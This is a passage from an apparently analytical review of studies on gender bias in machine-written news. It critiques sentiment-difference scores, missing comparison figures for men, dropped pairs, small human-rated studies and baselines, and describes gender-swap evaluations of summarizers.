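Later researchers have repeated the study's conclusion without these qualifications. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), for instance, lists the study in a table of earlier work as having found "notable discrimination against females". The sentiment figures don't support that summary for most of the models.

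### The missing figures for men

A rise in the sentiment scores for women doesn't prove fair treatment, because the scores for men may have risen more. Fang and colleagues don't publish a separate change for men, so readers can't tell a general shift in tone from one that affects only one gender.

The remedy is the difference in differences, the signed difference for female sentences minus the signed difference for male sentences:

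difference in differences = (F_h − F_o) − (M_h − M_o)

Here h is the generated article and o is the reference article. A negative result means the model lowered the sentiment scores for women relative to those for men.

In the four invented cases below, the reference article always scores 0.10 for women and 0.08 for men. The published method gives every case the same bias score, 0.12.

| What the model did | Generated score, women | Generated score, men | Bias score | Lower for women? | Difference in differences |
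|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote more warmly about both, especially men | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | No | −0.04 |
| Wrote more gloomily about both equally | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.12 | Yes | 0 |
| Wrote more harshly about women only | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Yes | −0.12 |
| Wrote more harshly about men only | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.12 | No | +0.12 |

The model that wrote more positively about everyone is not labeled "lower for women", even though women scored 0.02 above men in the reporter's article and 0.02 below men in the model's. The label is applied instead to the model that wrote more negatively about everyone, which left the gap between women and men unchanged from the reporter's article.

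Separate figures for women and men show which group accounts for a change in the gap between them. In the agency experiment in *Contaminated Collaboration*, switching from a neutral prompt to a biased one changed the share of agentic sentences by −0.303 for women and +0.021 for men. The difference in differences is −0.324, and nearly all of it comes from the decrease for women. The researchers could therefore conclude that the biased prompt suppressed women's agency and did little to increase men's.

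The difference-in-differences method is reliable only if a general change of style adds the same amount to the scores for women and men, but a style can also multiply them. Suppose the reference article scores 0.10 for women and 0.04 for men, and the model's more colorful prose doubles both. Women gain 0.10 and men gain 0.04, so the difference in differences is +0.06 even though the model did the same thing to both. A researcher can check for this by repeating the analysis on reference articles with similar scores for women and men. The result would still measure only tone, not attitude.

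### When a model leaves women out

Only 10.6 percent of the 8,629 headlines count toward ChatGPT's female-lower share. Most of the others were excluded because at least one article in the pair had no female sentences.

Some of that loss is unavoidable because many news stories are not about women. But 2,045 of ChatGPT's usable pairs had a reference article with at least one female word, and only 45 percent as many pairs reached the sentiment comparison for women. The figure is 51 percent for Cohere and 36 percent for Grover, the one model that clearly used a smaller share of female words than the journalists did. Some of the missing pairs had a reference article with no female sentences to begin with, such as one whose only female word is in a sentence mostly about men. The published counts don't separate these pairs from those in which a model removed women from the story.

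Leaving women out can improve a model's result. Suppose two models each write 100 articles from reports about women. The first includes the woman every time, and 40 of its articles score lower than the reporter's, so its female-lower share is 40 percent. The second leaves the woman out of 50 articles, and 15 of the other 50 score lower, so its share is 30 percent. The second model looks fairer even though it left out half of the women.

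The remaining pairs are also unlikely to be typical. A model given only the headline has no information about a female economist whom the reporter quoted in the ninth paragraph. The sample therefore probably overrepresents stories centered on women, such as profiles and women's sports coverage, relative to those in which women appear as experts, officials or witnesses.

The omission of women also makes the main score hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues don't say how they treat a gender that is missing from one article in a pair. If they skip it, 73 percent of ChatGPT's pairs measure only how it wrote about men. If they score it as zero, leaving out a woman whose description by the reporter scored 0.20 produces a difference of 0.20. The main score would then count an omission as a change in tone, and as a larger change the more favorably the reporter had described her.

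### What the published scores are still good for

The scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging any one model. All seven models were given the same headlines and were scored with the same word lists and sentiment tool. If two models have similar noise floors, subtracting one score from the other cancels most of that noise.

GPT-2's score is 0.03 higher than Cohere's, a gap about five times the margin of error. Short articles don't explain the gap, because GPT-3-curie wrote much shorter articles than GPT-2 and still scored lower. GPT-2 did depart further from the journalists' tone than Cohere, but the scores don't show whether the cause was bias or text that strayed from the headline.

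Smaller gaps, such as ChatGPT's lead of 0.0017 over GPT-3-davinci, remain uncertain. Testing both models on the same headlines could narrow the margin of error, because a story that is hard for one model to match is often hard for the other. But their scores on individual headlines would need a correlation of about 0.93 for a gap this small to be statistically significant.

Absolute differences also capture deviations that cancel out in a signed average. If a model is too harsh toward women in half of its stories and too flattering in the other half, its average signed difference can be zero. Steen and Markert's sexist summarizer looked nearly unbiased for this reason. An editor may also want to know how far a model's tone tends to differ from a reporter's, regardless of direction or gender. The published score is a reasonable measure of that, but calling it "gender bias" requires more evidence.

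Fang and colleagues also published the number of pairs and a confidence interval for nearly every average, and all of these checks depend on those figures.

### A sounder analysis

A better study would start with a paired test of the signed differences. For every pair in which both articles have female and male sentences, the researcher would calculate the difference in differences, average it across pairs and work out the margin of error from how much it varies between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach when two models answer the same questions, because subtracting within each question removes variation in difficulty between questions. In news, it removes variation in how sad the stories are.

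The existing data may be enough for this test. If the standard deviation s is about 0.17 for both genders and all 914 of ChatGPT's pairs also have male sentences in both articles, the margin of error on the average difference in differences would be about 0.015. It would be a little wider if the differences contain as many extreme values as the falls in sentiment seem to. An average of −0.03 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but −0.01 would not. Fang and colleagues' data is public, so another team could run this test without generating new articles.

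The margin of error also has to allow for articles that cover the same story, because they are not independent tests of a model. One topic that Fang and colleagues' software associated with men has "trump", "desantis", "indictment" and "dominion" among its typical words, which suggests that many articles covered the same few running stories. Miller's solution is to group related items and calculate the error by group. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, this tripled the margin of error.

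#### Several articles per headline

Having the model write several articles per headline measures its random variation and reduces the effect of that variation on the average score. In Miller's example, which uses questions with right and wrong answers, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Each additional answer helps less, because the differences between questions remain.

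Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many tests and found that random variation between a model's answers to the same question usually affects the results more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest gap between two models that an ordinary comparison can reliably detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. The tests mostly cover mathematics and code, so the gain for news could be quite different.

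Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, until it writes the same article every time. That article is still only one of many the model could have written, but its quirks are now counted as the model's fixed behavior. In one of Miller's examples, removing the randomness tripled the variation between questions, which generating more answers to each question cannot reduce.

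Trhlik and Stenetorp's three articles per summary don't measure this kind of variation, because each came from a different prompt.

#### A second human article

Generating more articles per story reduces only the model's share of the noise. A researcher can't get five independent versions of the same story from a reporter because, as Wang points out, people can't forget their earlier thoughts and answer afresh. If the reporter's article and the model's contribute equally to the random variation, averaging five generated articles makes s 23 percent smaller, and averaging an unlimited number would make it only 29 percent smaller.

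News organizations often cover the same event, so a researcher could instead apply the same formula to two human-written articles about it. The average score across such pairs would estimate the noise floor directly, without assuming a bell curve. If two journalists differ by 0.13 on average, a model's score of 0.14 is unremarkable, but if they differ by only 0.05, most of the model's score needs another explanation.

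*Man Made Language Models?* (2025) shows how much a second human baseline can change a conclusion. The study measured masculine generics (masculine words used for people of any gender) and compared several models with two collections of human-written text. Every model had a higher rate of bias than one collection, but the models were about level with the other. If the study had used only the first collection, it would have found that the models were more biased than people.

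Fang and colleagues' collection contains some articles that could be used for such a baseline. Its New York Times and Reuters articles overlap for three weeks in April 2023, so a researcher could match articles on the same event and score each pair. The sample would be small and would overrepresent major news, since only one outlet is likely to run a given feature or local story. Articles that draw heavily on another outlet's text would also have to be excluded, because they would make journalists look more alike than they are.

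Two human articles per event would also allow an exact correction for chance differences. Lum and colleagues show that if a score uses squared differences instead of absolute ones, the part due to chance adds to the real part and can be subtracted. In a news study, the researcher would average the squared differences between model and reporter, then subtract the model's variance, estimated from repeat generations, and the reporter's, estimated using the second human article. The remainder would measure how much the model's treatment of women departs from the journalists' beyond ordinary variation, even if the departures go in opposite directions.

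#### Counting omissions separately

To account for the pairs that drop out, the researcher can sort all 8,629 stories into four groups by whether female sentences appear in both articles, only the reporter's, only the model's, or neither. Stories in the second group are those in which the model left women out, and stories in the third are those in which it added them. The researcher also needs the same counts for men, because a short article will omit many of the people in a long one regardless of gender.

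Even then, men may remain in the shortened story more often than women just because journalists mention them more. Cutting each reference article to the length of the generated one before counting would remove some of that advantage. It would also show whether the reporter mentioned women in the opening paragraphs or near the end, where a shorter version would probably omit them.

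## Studies in which people judged the articles

Readers can notice condescension, or a failure to interview the women concerned, that sentiment software can't detect. In two studies, people judged human-written and machine-written news for gender bias. Neither study found clearly more bias in the machine-written articles, but both were small enough to have missed a large difference.

### GPT-2 trained on cable news

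Nah and colleagues collected transcripts of CNN and Fox News programs on abortion and immigration from 2012 to 2022, 500 for each network and topic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on these transcripts and had it write an equal number of pieces. The prompt was only the word "abortion" or "immigration", so no machine-written piece corresponds to a particular transcript, and the study compares whole bodies of text instead of pairs.

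Three trained graduate students judged whether the abortion pieces were biased against women or men and whether their overall tone was positive, neutral or negative. Their Krippendorff's alpha for bias against women was 0.82, compared with 0.11 for the untrained readers in Wessel and colleagues' experiment. Training probably narrowed what the students looked for. In one of the study's examples of bias against women, a speaker complains that killing a pregnant woman brings two murder charges while an abortion brings none. Many readers would call that an argument against abortion, so the students may have agreed partly because they were identifying a political position.

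Nah and colleagues used 10 percent of the articles to train the coders and 20 percent to check their agreement, and the coders then rated the remaining 70 percent. With 500 articles per group, that would be 350 per group, but the published test statistics fit only 70. For CNN, 12 biased articles out of 70 by people and 13 out of 70 by the model give the published chi-square of 0.0487. With 350 per group, the same percentages would give about 0.24. Perhaps the coders started from samples of 100. The table shows the counts out of 70 that reproduce the published tests.

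| Judgment | CNN, human | CNN, machine | Fox News, human | Fox News, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against women | 12 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Biased against men | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Positive overall tone | 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The published rates of bias against women are 17 percent for CNN's transcripts and 19 percent for the machine-written versions (p = 0.83). For Fox News, the rates are 14 percent for the transcripts and 13 percent for the machine-written versions (p = 0.61). The 13 percent should apparently be 11 percent, since the p-value matches a count of 8 biased pieces among the 70 machine-written ones.

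With 70 pieces per group, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of biased pieces from 17 percent to about 38 percent. It would usually have missed a model that produced 50 percent more biased pieces than the network. Combining the two networks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, with rates of 15.7 percent for people and 15.0 percent for the model, and a margin of error on the difference of about plus or minus 8 percentage points.

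The difference in tone is clearer. Neither network's test was significant by itself, but with the two networks combined, the model wrote 14 positive pieces out of 140 and people wrote 3, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. This fits Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' finding that machine-written news is more cheerful.

The difference in length complicates the comparison. After cleaning, the abortion transcripts averaged 2,780 words for CNN and 4,078 for Fox News, while the machine-written pieces averaged 518. If the coders read each piece in full, they had five to eight times as much text in which to find a biased passage when the piece was human. Equal rates per piece could therefore mean that the model's text was more biased per word.

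#### Why the word counts moved in opposite directions

Nah and colleagues also counted gendered words, using Dacon and Liu's dictionary. The ratio of female to male words was higher in the machine text than in the human text for CNN, but lower for Fox News. The ten most frequent words of each gender show why, and the table gives the number of female words for every 100 male words among them.

| Female words | CNN, human | CNN, machine | Fox News, human | Fox News, machine |
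|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" or "women" | 8 | 23 | 6 | 15 |
| "She" and "her" | 21 | 11 | 24 | 16 |
| Other | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 37 | 36 | 34 |

For both networks, "woman" and "women" were much more common in the model's text than in the human transcripts, while "she" and "her" were less common. Nah and colleagues found with coreference software that pronouns in the human transcripts mostly referred to politicians such as Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Mitt Romney. The model rarely discussed particular politicians and wrote about abortion in general, so its pronouns more often referred to "a woman" or "a person".

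For CNN, the gain in "woman" and "women" was larger than the loss of pronouns. For Fox News, the gain was smaller than CNN's and slightly smaller than the losses. The subject matter may explain the difference, since the CNN version of the model wrote more about women's rights and the Fox News version more about law and the Catholic Church. Neither change in the ratio is good evidence about bias. The dictionary also counts "governor", "mayor" and "host" as male, even when a woman holds the job.

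A summary by the University of Florida's *Beyond the Byline* reports that the machine-written articles contained less gender bias than the human ones, which is a stronger claim than the study makes. The gender tests are based on counts of 21 and 22.

### Six readers and GPT-4o

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, used a newer model and matched articles. They chose 11 human-written articles from a collection published in 2023 and 2024, focusing on politics, social issues and people in need. GPT-4o produced two versions of each, one as an editor revising the original text and one as a writer producing its own article on the same topic.

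A convenience sample of six people rated the articles in random order without being told which were machine-written. The researchers had corrected telltale formatting, such as stray asterisks, but left the wording alone. Readers scored gender bias from -3 (biased against a group) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (supportive of it). The scores covered discrimination against women, men or transgender people. The researchers averaged the readers' scores for each article and compared the versions.

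| Version by GPT-4o | Average change in gender score | Median change, originals first rated negative | Median change, originals first rated positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited article | +0.174 | +0.875 (p = 0.38) | 0 (p = 0.70) |
| Generated article | -0.024 | +0.75 (p = 0.38) | -0.333 (p = 0.37) |

Articles that readers had found hostile improved, and those they had found supportive stayed the same or became less supportive. None of these changes is statistically significant. If the published variances describe the 11 article-level changes, the margin of error on each average change is about 0.75 points, several times the larger of the two averages. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi conclude that GPT-4o shows less bias when it edits than when it writes, but chance could easily produce a gap of 0.2 points.

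The selection of articles also limits the result. The researchers picked the 11 by hand to cover several kinds of bias, so the set contains far more hostile material than a normal day's news. An editor can't tell from these averages what GPT-4o does to a routine council report.

### Neutrality as a possible harm

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi interpret the pattern as a pull toward neutrality, and argue that neutrality can do harm. On their scale, an article can score high by quoting the people affected, so a fall from +2 to 0 may mean that the story leaves those people out.

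Suppose a reporter covers the closing of a maternity ward through interviews with three patients, and the model's version gives only the closing date and the hospital's reasons. The model's article contains nothing hostile to women, and TextBlob might even rate it as more positive because it leaves out the patients' anger. But readers would learn much less about what the closing meant for the women who used the ward.

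Kaeberlein and Alikanhi also worry that calm prose makes doubtful claims more believable. Their readers rated the edited articles 0.297 points more factual than the originals on average, but the change was not significant either for articles whose originals they had found convincing or for the rest. Readers also tended to find politely written articles more truthful, but this is a correlation, and accurate articles may simply be more polite.

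Research on other kinds of writing gives partial support. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people without access. However, the heavy users chose to rely on it and may have cared less about the question to begin with. GPT-4o, rather than a person, judged which essays were neutral.

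Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of self-selection, and the models look less neutral in it. Three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, following feedback that human experts had given the students. When the students revised their own essays, their use of emotional words typically changed by less than 5 percent. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent, and tended to push the essays toward support for self-driving cars. The revisions seem to have moved the essays toward a position that came from the models, which may be neutral on some questions and favor one side on others.

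Gender-neutral wording can also leave out women but not men. In the University of Washington study of animal stories, the models left most characters without a gender but made nearly all the rest male. The study's senior author, Walsh, suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias where a character's gender is unclear.

By contrast, *A Feminist Analysis of Gender Bias in Artificially Created and Human News*, a close reading of World Cup coverage, found that the AI versions included more diverse voices than the EuroNews originals and were generally less biased. Whether a model drops people from a story may depend on the subject and on how much of the original article the prompt contains.

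### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for Kaeberlein and Alikanhi's pattern. Extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones, because chance helped to make the first ones extreme. If six readers give an article an unusually harsh score, part of that score probably reflects a hasty reading or a bad mood, so a second rating will tend to be closer to average even if the article is unchanged.

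The effect is large when readers disagree. The reliability of an average rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between articles:

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of readers and r is the reliability of a single reader. With Wessel and colleagues' value of 0.11 for r, the average of six readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.66 ÷ 1.55, or about 0.43. As an invented example, if the average article scores zero and one panel rates an article at -1.5, another panel can be expected to rate it at about -0.64. That is a shift of +0.86 with no change in the text, about as large as the shifts in the table above.

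The effect in Kaeberlein and Alikanhi's study should be smaller than this because the same people rated all the versions. A consistently severe reader rates both the original and the edit severely, so the severity cancels out when the two ratings are compared. Only a reader's inconsistency from one article to the next causes regression.

Regression to the mean can't explain all of the readers' scores, because it would lower high scores by about the same amount in the edited and generated versions. For perceived factuality, the originals that had scored well rose by a median of 0.3 points after editing, but the generated articles on the same topics scored 0.917 points lower (p = 0.003), so readers evidently noticed a real difference. The gender scores show no such contrast, so regression is still enough to explain them.

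Random assignment solves the problem. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, chose the ten headlines that a group of conservatives trusted least, out of 20 opinion headlines from the liberal network MSNBC. OpenAI's o3-mini then replaced emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". A new group of 176 Republicans saw either the original or the softened version of each headline, chosen at random. The original headlines probably seemed a little less objectionable to these readers than to the group that picked them, but this affects both versions equally, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the softening.

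The softened headlines scored 0.09 points lower for anti-conservative bias on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference within the margin of error. A deeper rewrite that changed the headlines' framing did make conservatives trust them more. The study concerns political bias, but it raises a doubt about dictionary scores for gender too, because changing adjectives can shift a sentiment score a lot without making readers perceive less bias.

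### Human ratings and automated ones

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi also tested whether a language model could replace their readers. They adapted prompts from *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a tool that uses GPT models to analyze news coverage, and had the model rate the same articles on the same seven-point scales. The model's gender ratings matched the readers' for 10 of 33 articles (30.3 percent), and its tone ratings matched for 18.2 percent. It gave an article that dismissed sexism, racism, homophobia and transphobia as fictional the same rating as one that condemned them.

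Exact agreement on a seven-point scale is a strict test, because a rating of 1 counts as a failure when the readers gave a 2. It would be fairer to compare the model's result with how often one reader's rating matched the average of the other five. If readers disagree as much as Wessel and colleagues' participants did, one reader might do little better than the model.

Wessel and colleagues made a larger comparison, covering four kinds of bias, and found correlations of 0.26 to 0.51 between human and model ratings of the same articles. Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, so a researcher who checks one model against another could mistake a shared error for accuracy. All four models also gave lower bias ratings on average, between 2.09 and 2.45 on the six-point scale, compared with 3.11 for the human participants.

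Models can also wrongly predict what will change readers' opinions. When Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini imitate each of their 176 Republican participants, the simulated readers rated the softened headlines 0.44 points less biased, about five times the human figure. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also predicted an effect that the human readers didn't show.

Other studies report more favorable results, but the people in them saw the model's answers first. In *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025), GPT-4o mini matched the majority of five annotators on 92.5 percent of ratings. The annotators could see the model's scores and reasons while giving their own ratings. *Media Bias Detector* deliberately asked people to check whether GPT's answers were sound rather than label the articles blind. People often accept a score after reading a plausible explanation for it, so these figures probably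 overstate how well the models would match independent readers.

### Why Fang and colleagues reached a different conclusion

Fang and colleagues concluded that all seven of their models were substantially biased against women, and GPT-2 had the worst sentiment score. Yet coders found that Nah and colleagues' GPT-2 was about as biased as the news networks. A difference in training could explain this. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-2 only a headline to write from, whereas Nah and colleagues first trained it on the same transcripts they compared it with, so it had learned to imitate them, including any bias against women.

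The human-written baselines also differ. Coders found bias against women in about one in six of the cable transcripts, which consist largely of hosts and guests arguing about abortion. A model can be quite biased and still be no worse than these transcripts. Articles from The New York Times and Reuters are probably a stricter standard.

Whether the articles are matched also matters. Nah and colleagues compared overall rates, in which differences in opposite directions cancel out, while Fang and colleagues' score adds them up. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi matched their articles, but when they had the model edit, they gave it much more information than a headline provides. They also used GPT-4o, which is newer than any model in Fang and colleagues' study.

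The two approaches also measure different things. Coders looked for passages that were biased against women, while TextBlob averaged the scores of adjectives. A slightly more negative article could count against a model in Fang and colleagues' analysis even if a coder would find no biased passages in it.

The studies differ much less in their numbers than in their conclusions. Fang and colleagues' sentiment figures don't show a general shift against women. The two studies in which people judged the articles found no such shift either, but with 280 coded pieces in one and 11 original articles in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

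### A larger human study

No larger study of this kind on gender appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. In *La era del sensacionalismo artificial*, Melero-Lázaro, García-Ull and Rodríguez-Cárcela (2025) coded 1,000 crime and accident headlines written by ChatGPT. Among the headlines that mentioned a person's sex, more identified men than women. Men commit most violent crime, so that imbalance is weak evidence of bias without a count from real crime headlines. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) shows that recruiting enough readers is feasible. Its 599 Swiss participants rated the credibility, readability and expertise of articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or written entirely by AI, but they did not rate gender bias.

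A study would need about 900 articles in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in biased articles from 15 to 20 percent. Nah and colleagues had 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written articles on abortion, so coding all of them would have been enough. A paired study should randomly assign each reader to one version of a story and have a second panel rate the originals again. Comparing the two panels' ratings of the originals would show how much of any apparent move toward neutrality is regression to the mean.

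## Other standards of comparison, including gender-swapped texts

Fang and colleagues compare every model's output with articles from The New York Times and Reuters. A model that copied each reference article word for word would therefore score zero, even if the reporters had quoted few women. A model that quoted more women than the reporters would get a worse score.

Suppose a reporter's business story contains 3 female words and 9 male ones, a female share of 25 percent. One model writes the story with a female share of 50 percent and another with a share of zero. Both shares differ from the reporter's by 25 points, so both models get a word-share score of 0.25, although the first used female and male words equally and the second used no female words. The signed difference has opposite signs for the two models, but using it still means treating the reporter's 25 percent as correct.

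### How unequal the newspaper standard is

*Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* reports women's average share of quotes in Canadian news articles from 2019 to 2024 by topic, world region and year, and groups the 990 averages into clusters. The largest cluster, with 84 percent of the averages, has a mean of 25 percent. The second, more than half of it health and culture coverage, has a mean of 31 percent. The third contains only four averages, concentrated in sport and mobility, and has a mean of 19 percent. More than 85 percent of the topics and regions tracked over time showed no movement toward equal shares.

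Women's share of quotes was also low in stories about companies and the economy. A quarter of Fang and colleagues' reference articles are Reuters business stories, so if Reuters resembles the Canadian outlets, women's share of quotes is especially low in those articles.

The share of women in news articles can be low even when journalists are fair, because men hold most of the top positions in politics, business and sports. A report on a board meeting, for example, will quote the board's members. The newspaper baseline reflects both inequality in the world and reporters' choices, and a model that matches it reproduces both.

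Fang and colleagues concede that their two outlets may be biased in what they report, but say they are measuring presentation bias, because prompting the models with real headlines keeps coverage bias at about the human level. However, a headline only partly determines who appears in a story, and the rest depends on the model.

The word shares provide a partial check on this reply. Averaged over all stories, every model except Grover used about the same share of female words as the journalists, but the shares often differed widely in individual stories. The reply therefore holds for most models' totals but not for individual pairs of articles, whose scores reflect both which people the model wrote about and how it described them.

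### Equal shares, labor statistics and surveys

The obvious alternative is equal shares for women and men. Steen and Markert call this equality of outcome and reject it for news summaries, because a summarizer could only achieve it by counteracting the imbalance in its source, which would make the summary less accurate. They ask instead that a summarizer not amplify the imbalance. In their two collections of news articles, 62 and 74 percent of the gendered words were male, so even a summarizer that ignores gender would look biased if judged by an equal split.

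Researchers can also compare a model's characters with the real workforce or with people's beliefs about it. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) did both in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Software inferred the main character's gender from the name and was right in 98.8 percent of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked by hand.

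Women were the main characters in roughly 65 to 80 percent of the stories, depending on the model. In 35 occupations, at least 80 percent of the characters were women, while only five were as heavily male. For the typical occupation, men made up less than 20 percent of each model's characters, compared with 47.3 percent of American workers and 56.5 percent in an older survey of how people perceive these jobs.

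Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most female to most male in the stories, the workforce and the survey. All ten models' rankings were closer to the survey's than to the workforce's. The models made nearly every job more female but kept the stereotyped order, so a comparison of averages alone would have missed the stereotype.

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, found a skew in the other direction. The team, led from the World Bank, asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question. They also prompted the models, without mentioning gender, to write scripts and other media about a person in each role.

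When asked directly, the models gave answers close to the survey's. But in the media they generated, the main characters were more often male than the survey suggested for 19 of the 22 roles. The gap was largest for cooks. The models' direct answers implied that 16 percent of cooks are men, but 79 percent of the cooks in their media were men. The shift toward men was strong in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller but significant in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. For the three countries other than the United States, English prompts produced only small shifts that chance could explain, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem.

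Across all roles, men made up about 66 percent of the characters from the five general-purpose models. The verdict on that figure depends on the standard:

| Standard | Male share | The models' 66 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 16 points higher |
| The models' own direct answers | 44% | 22 points higher |
| Characters in film and television | about 75% | 9 points lower |

Kazemi and colleagues consider these comparisons rough, partly because they had to convert answers such as "most often men" into percentages. Still, the last row is closest to Fang and colleagues' method because it uses human-made media as the baseline. Against that baseline, the models slightly favored women.

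Neither study examined news. Chen and colleagues collected fiction, and Kazemi and colleagues collected material for videos, podcasts, films and images. Unlike a fiction writer, a reporter can't choose the gender of the surgeon in a story. The two studies' findings also conflict, which Kazemi and colleagues attribute to differences in roles, nationalities, languages and ways of identifying gender.

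They also tested whether instructions could correct the skew. Asking for balanced representation made seven of the eight models overrepresent women relative to the survey. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to -0.22. Asking the models to match each country's actual demographics avoided this overrepresentation but didn't reliably improve the match.

Kazemi and colleagues argue that choosing the target is a value judgment. A model that matches a survey repeats patterns that the people surveyed may want to change, and a model built for balance imposes its developer's values. In news, I think the choice should depend on what the model is writing. A description of a named person should match the facts. For an unnamed surgeon invented by the model, the share of women among surgeons is a sensible starting point. Neither standard helps with tone, because labor statistics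 don't determine how warmly an article should describe a surgeon.

### How gender swapping works

A gender-swapped pair avoids the need for an outside standard, because the comparison is between two outputs of the same model. For news, the procedure is:

1. Take an article or a set of notes and mark every mention of a person, including pronouns.
2. Make a female and a male version by changing first names, pronouns and titles. "Chief executive Mark Ellis said he would resign" becomes "Chief executive Laura Ellis said she would resign". Everything else stays the same.
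3. Have the model write from each version, preferably several times.
4. Score the outputs and subtract the male version's score from the female version's.

The facts are identical, so a consistent difference must come from the change of gender or from something that came with it, such as the associations of a particular first name. Using many names reduces the effect of any one name's associations.

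Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, developed an early version for sentiment. The team, most of it at DeepMind, swapped a name, occupation or country in the opening of a sentence and had a model continue both versions many times. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 and compared the two sets of scores:

sentiment distance = average, over every cutoff from 0 to 1, of |share of version A's scores above the cutoff − share of version B's scores above it|

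If version A's continuations score 0.4 and 0.6 and version B's score 0.5 and 0.7, the distance is 0.1. In the paper's main example, GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations about a friend who was a baker and 1,000 about a friend who was an accountant. The distance was 0.13, and the text about the baker was more positive.

Repetition matters because this distance, like Fang and colleagues' score, is never negative, so random variation alone makes it greater than zero on average. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two single continuations would differ by 0.33 on average even without bias. With 1,000 continuations per version, I estimate that chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.014, so the baker's advantage is far too large to be noise.

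Huang and colleagues also calculated the distance between a group's scores, such as those for all male names, and the scores for everyone. This measure can miss differences that cancel out across sentences.

### Swapped names in news summaries

Steen and Markert applied the method to news. They took 683 newswire articles whose names and pronouns people had already marked, and made 20 versions of each, 13,660 in all. In one set, half of the people in each article were women and half men, so that they competed for a place in the summary. In another set, everyone in an article had the same gender. They then ran the articles through seven summarizers: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which are built for summarizing, and three sizes of Llama 2.

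Gender had almost no effect on who was included in the summaries. The odds of inclusion for women and men differed by at most 4 percent for any model. To check that the test could detect a bias, Steen and Markert told one Llama model to focus on the women in the text, and the difference in odds rose from 4 to 71 percent.

For people the models invented, Steen and Markert measured how far the male share was from half. The seven scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, which means that men made up 81 to 94 percent of the invented people whose gender the software could identify.

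Some of these people were real. The Llama models often named figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Erich Honecker, sometimes by restoring a name that the researchers had changed. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to real CNN and BBC contributors, most of them men. Changing last names as well as first names made little difference. So an old article can test a model's memory along with its bias, which is another reason to use recent news.

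One version of BART, trained on BBC articles, also tended to point out a woman's gender when she was appointed to a powerful position. Its summaries contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, compared with one "first man" and no "first male". In one case, the model invented the claim that an executive was the first woman in the role. A sentiment score could easily rate such wording as positive, and a count of who appears in the summary would not detect it.

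*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) repeated the test on eight newer models as part of a larger set of fairness tests. It used 683 pairs of articles, each with one female and one male version, and asked the models for one-sentence summaries. The table shows five of the eight. A score of zero means no measured bias, and the highest possible score for invented people is 0.5.

| Model | Gendered words | Inclusion of people | Invented people |
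|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |

The pattern resembles the earlier one, with low scores for inclusion and high scores for invented people. No model did best on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score of the eight models for gendered words and the highest for invented people.

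Under Steen and Markert's formula, the 0.500 means that every invented person whose gender the software identified was of the same gender. A model that rarely invents anyone can reach this score by chance. Three invented people would all have the same gender one time in four if each was equally likely to be a man or a woman. The score also doesn't show how often a model invents people, so a model that invented three men would look worse than one that invented 300 men and 100 women.

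Both summary tests give the model a complete article, whereas Fang and colleagues' design starts from a headline. A model given a headline has to invent far more people, so the imbalance among invented people is probably the more relevant finding for their design.

### Swapped recipients in persuasive messages

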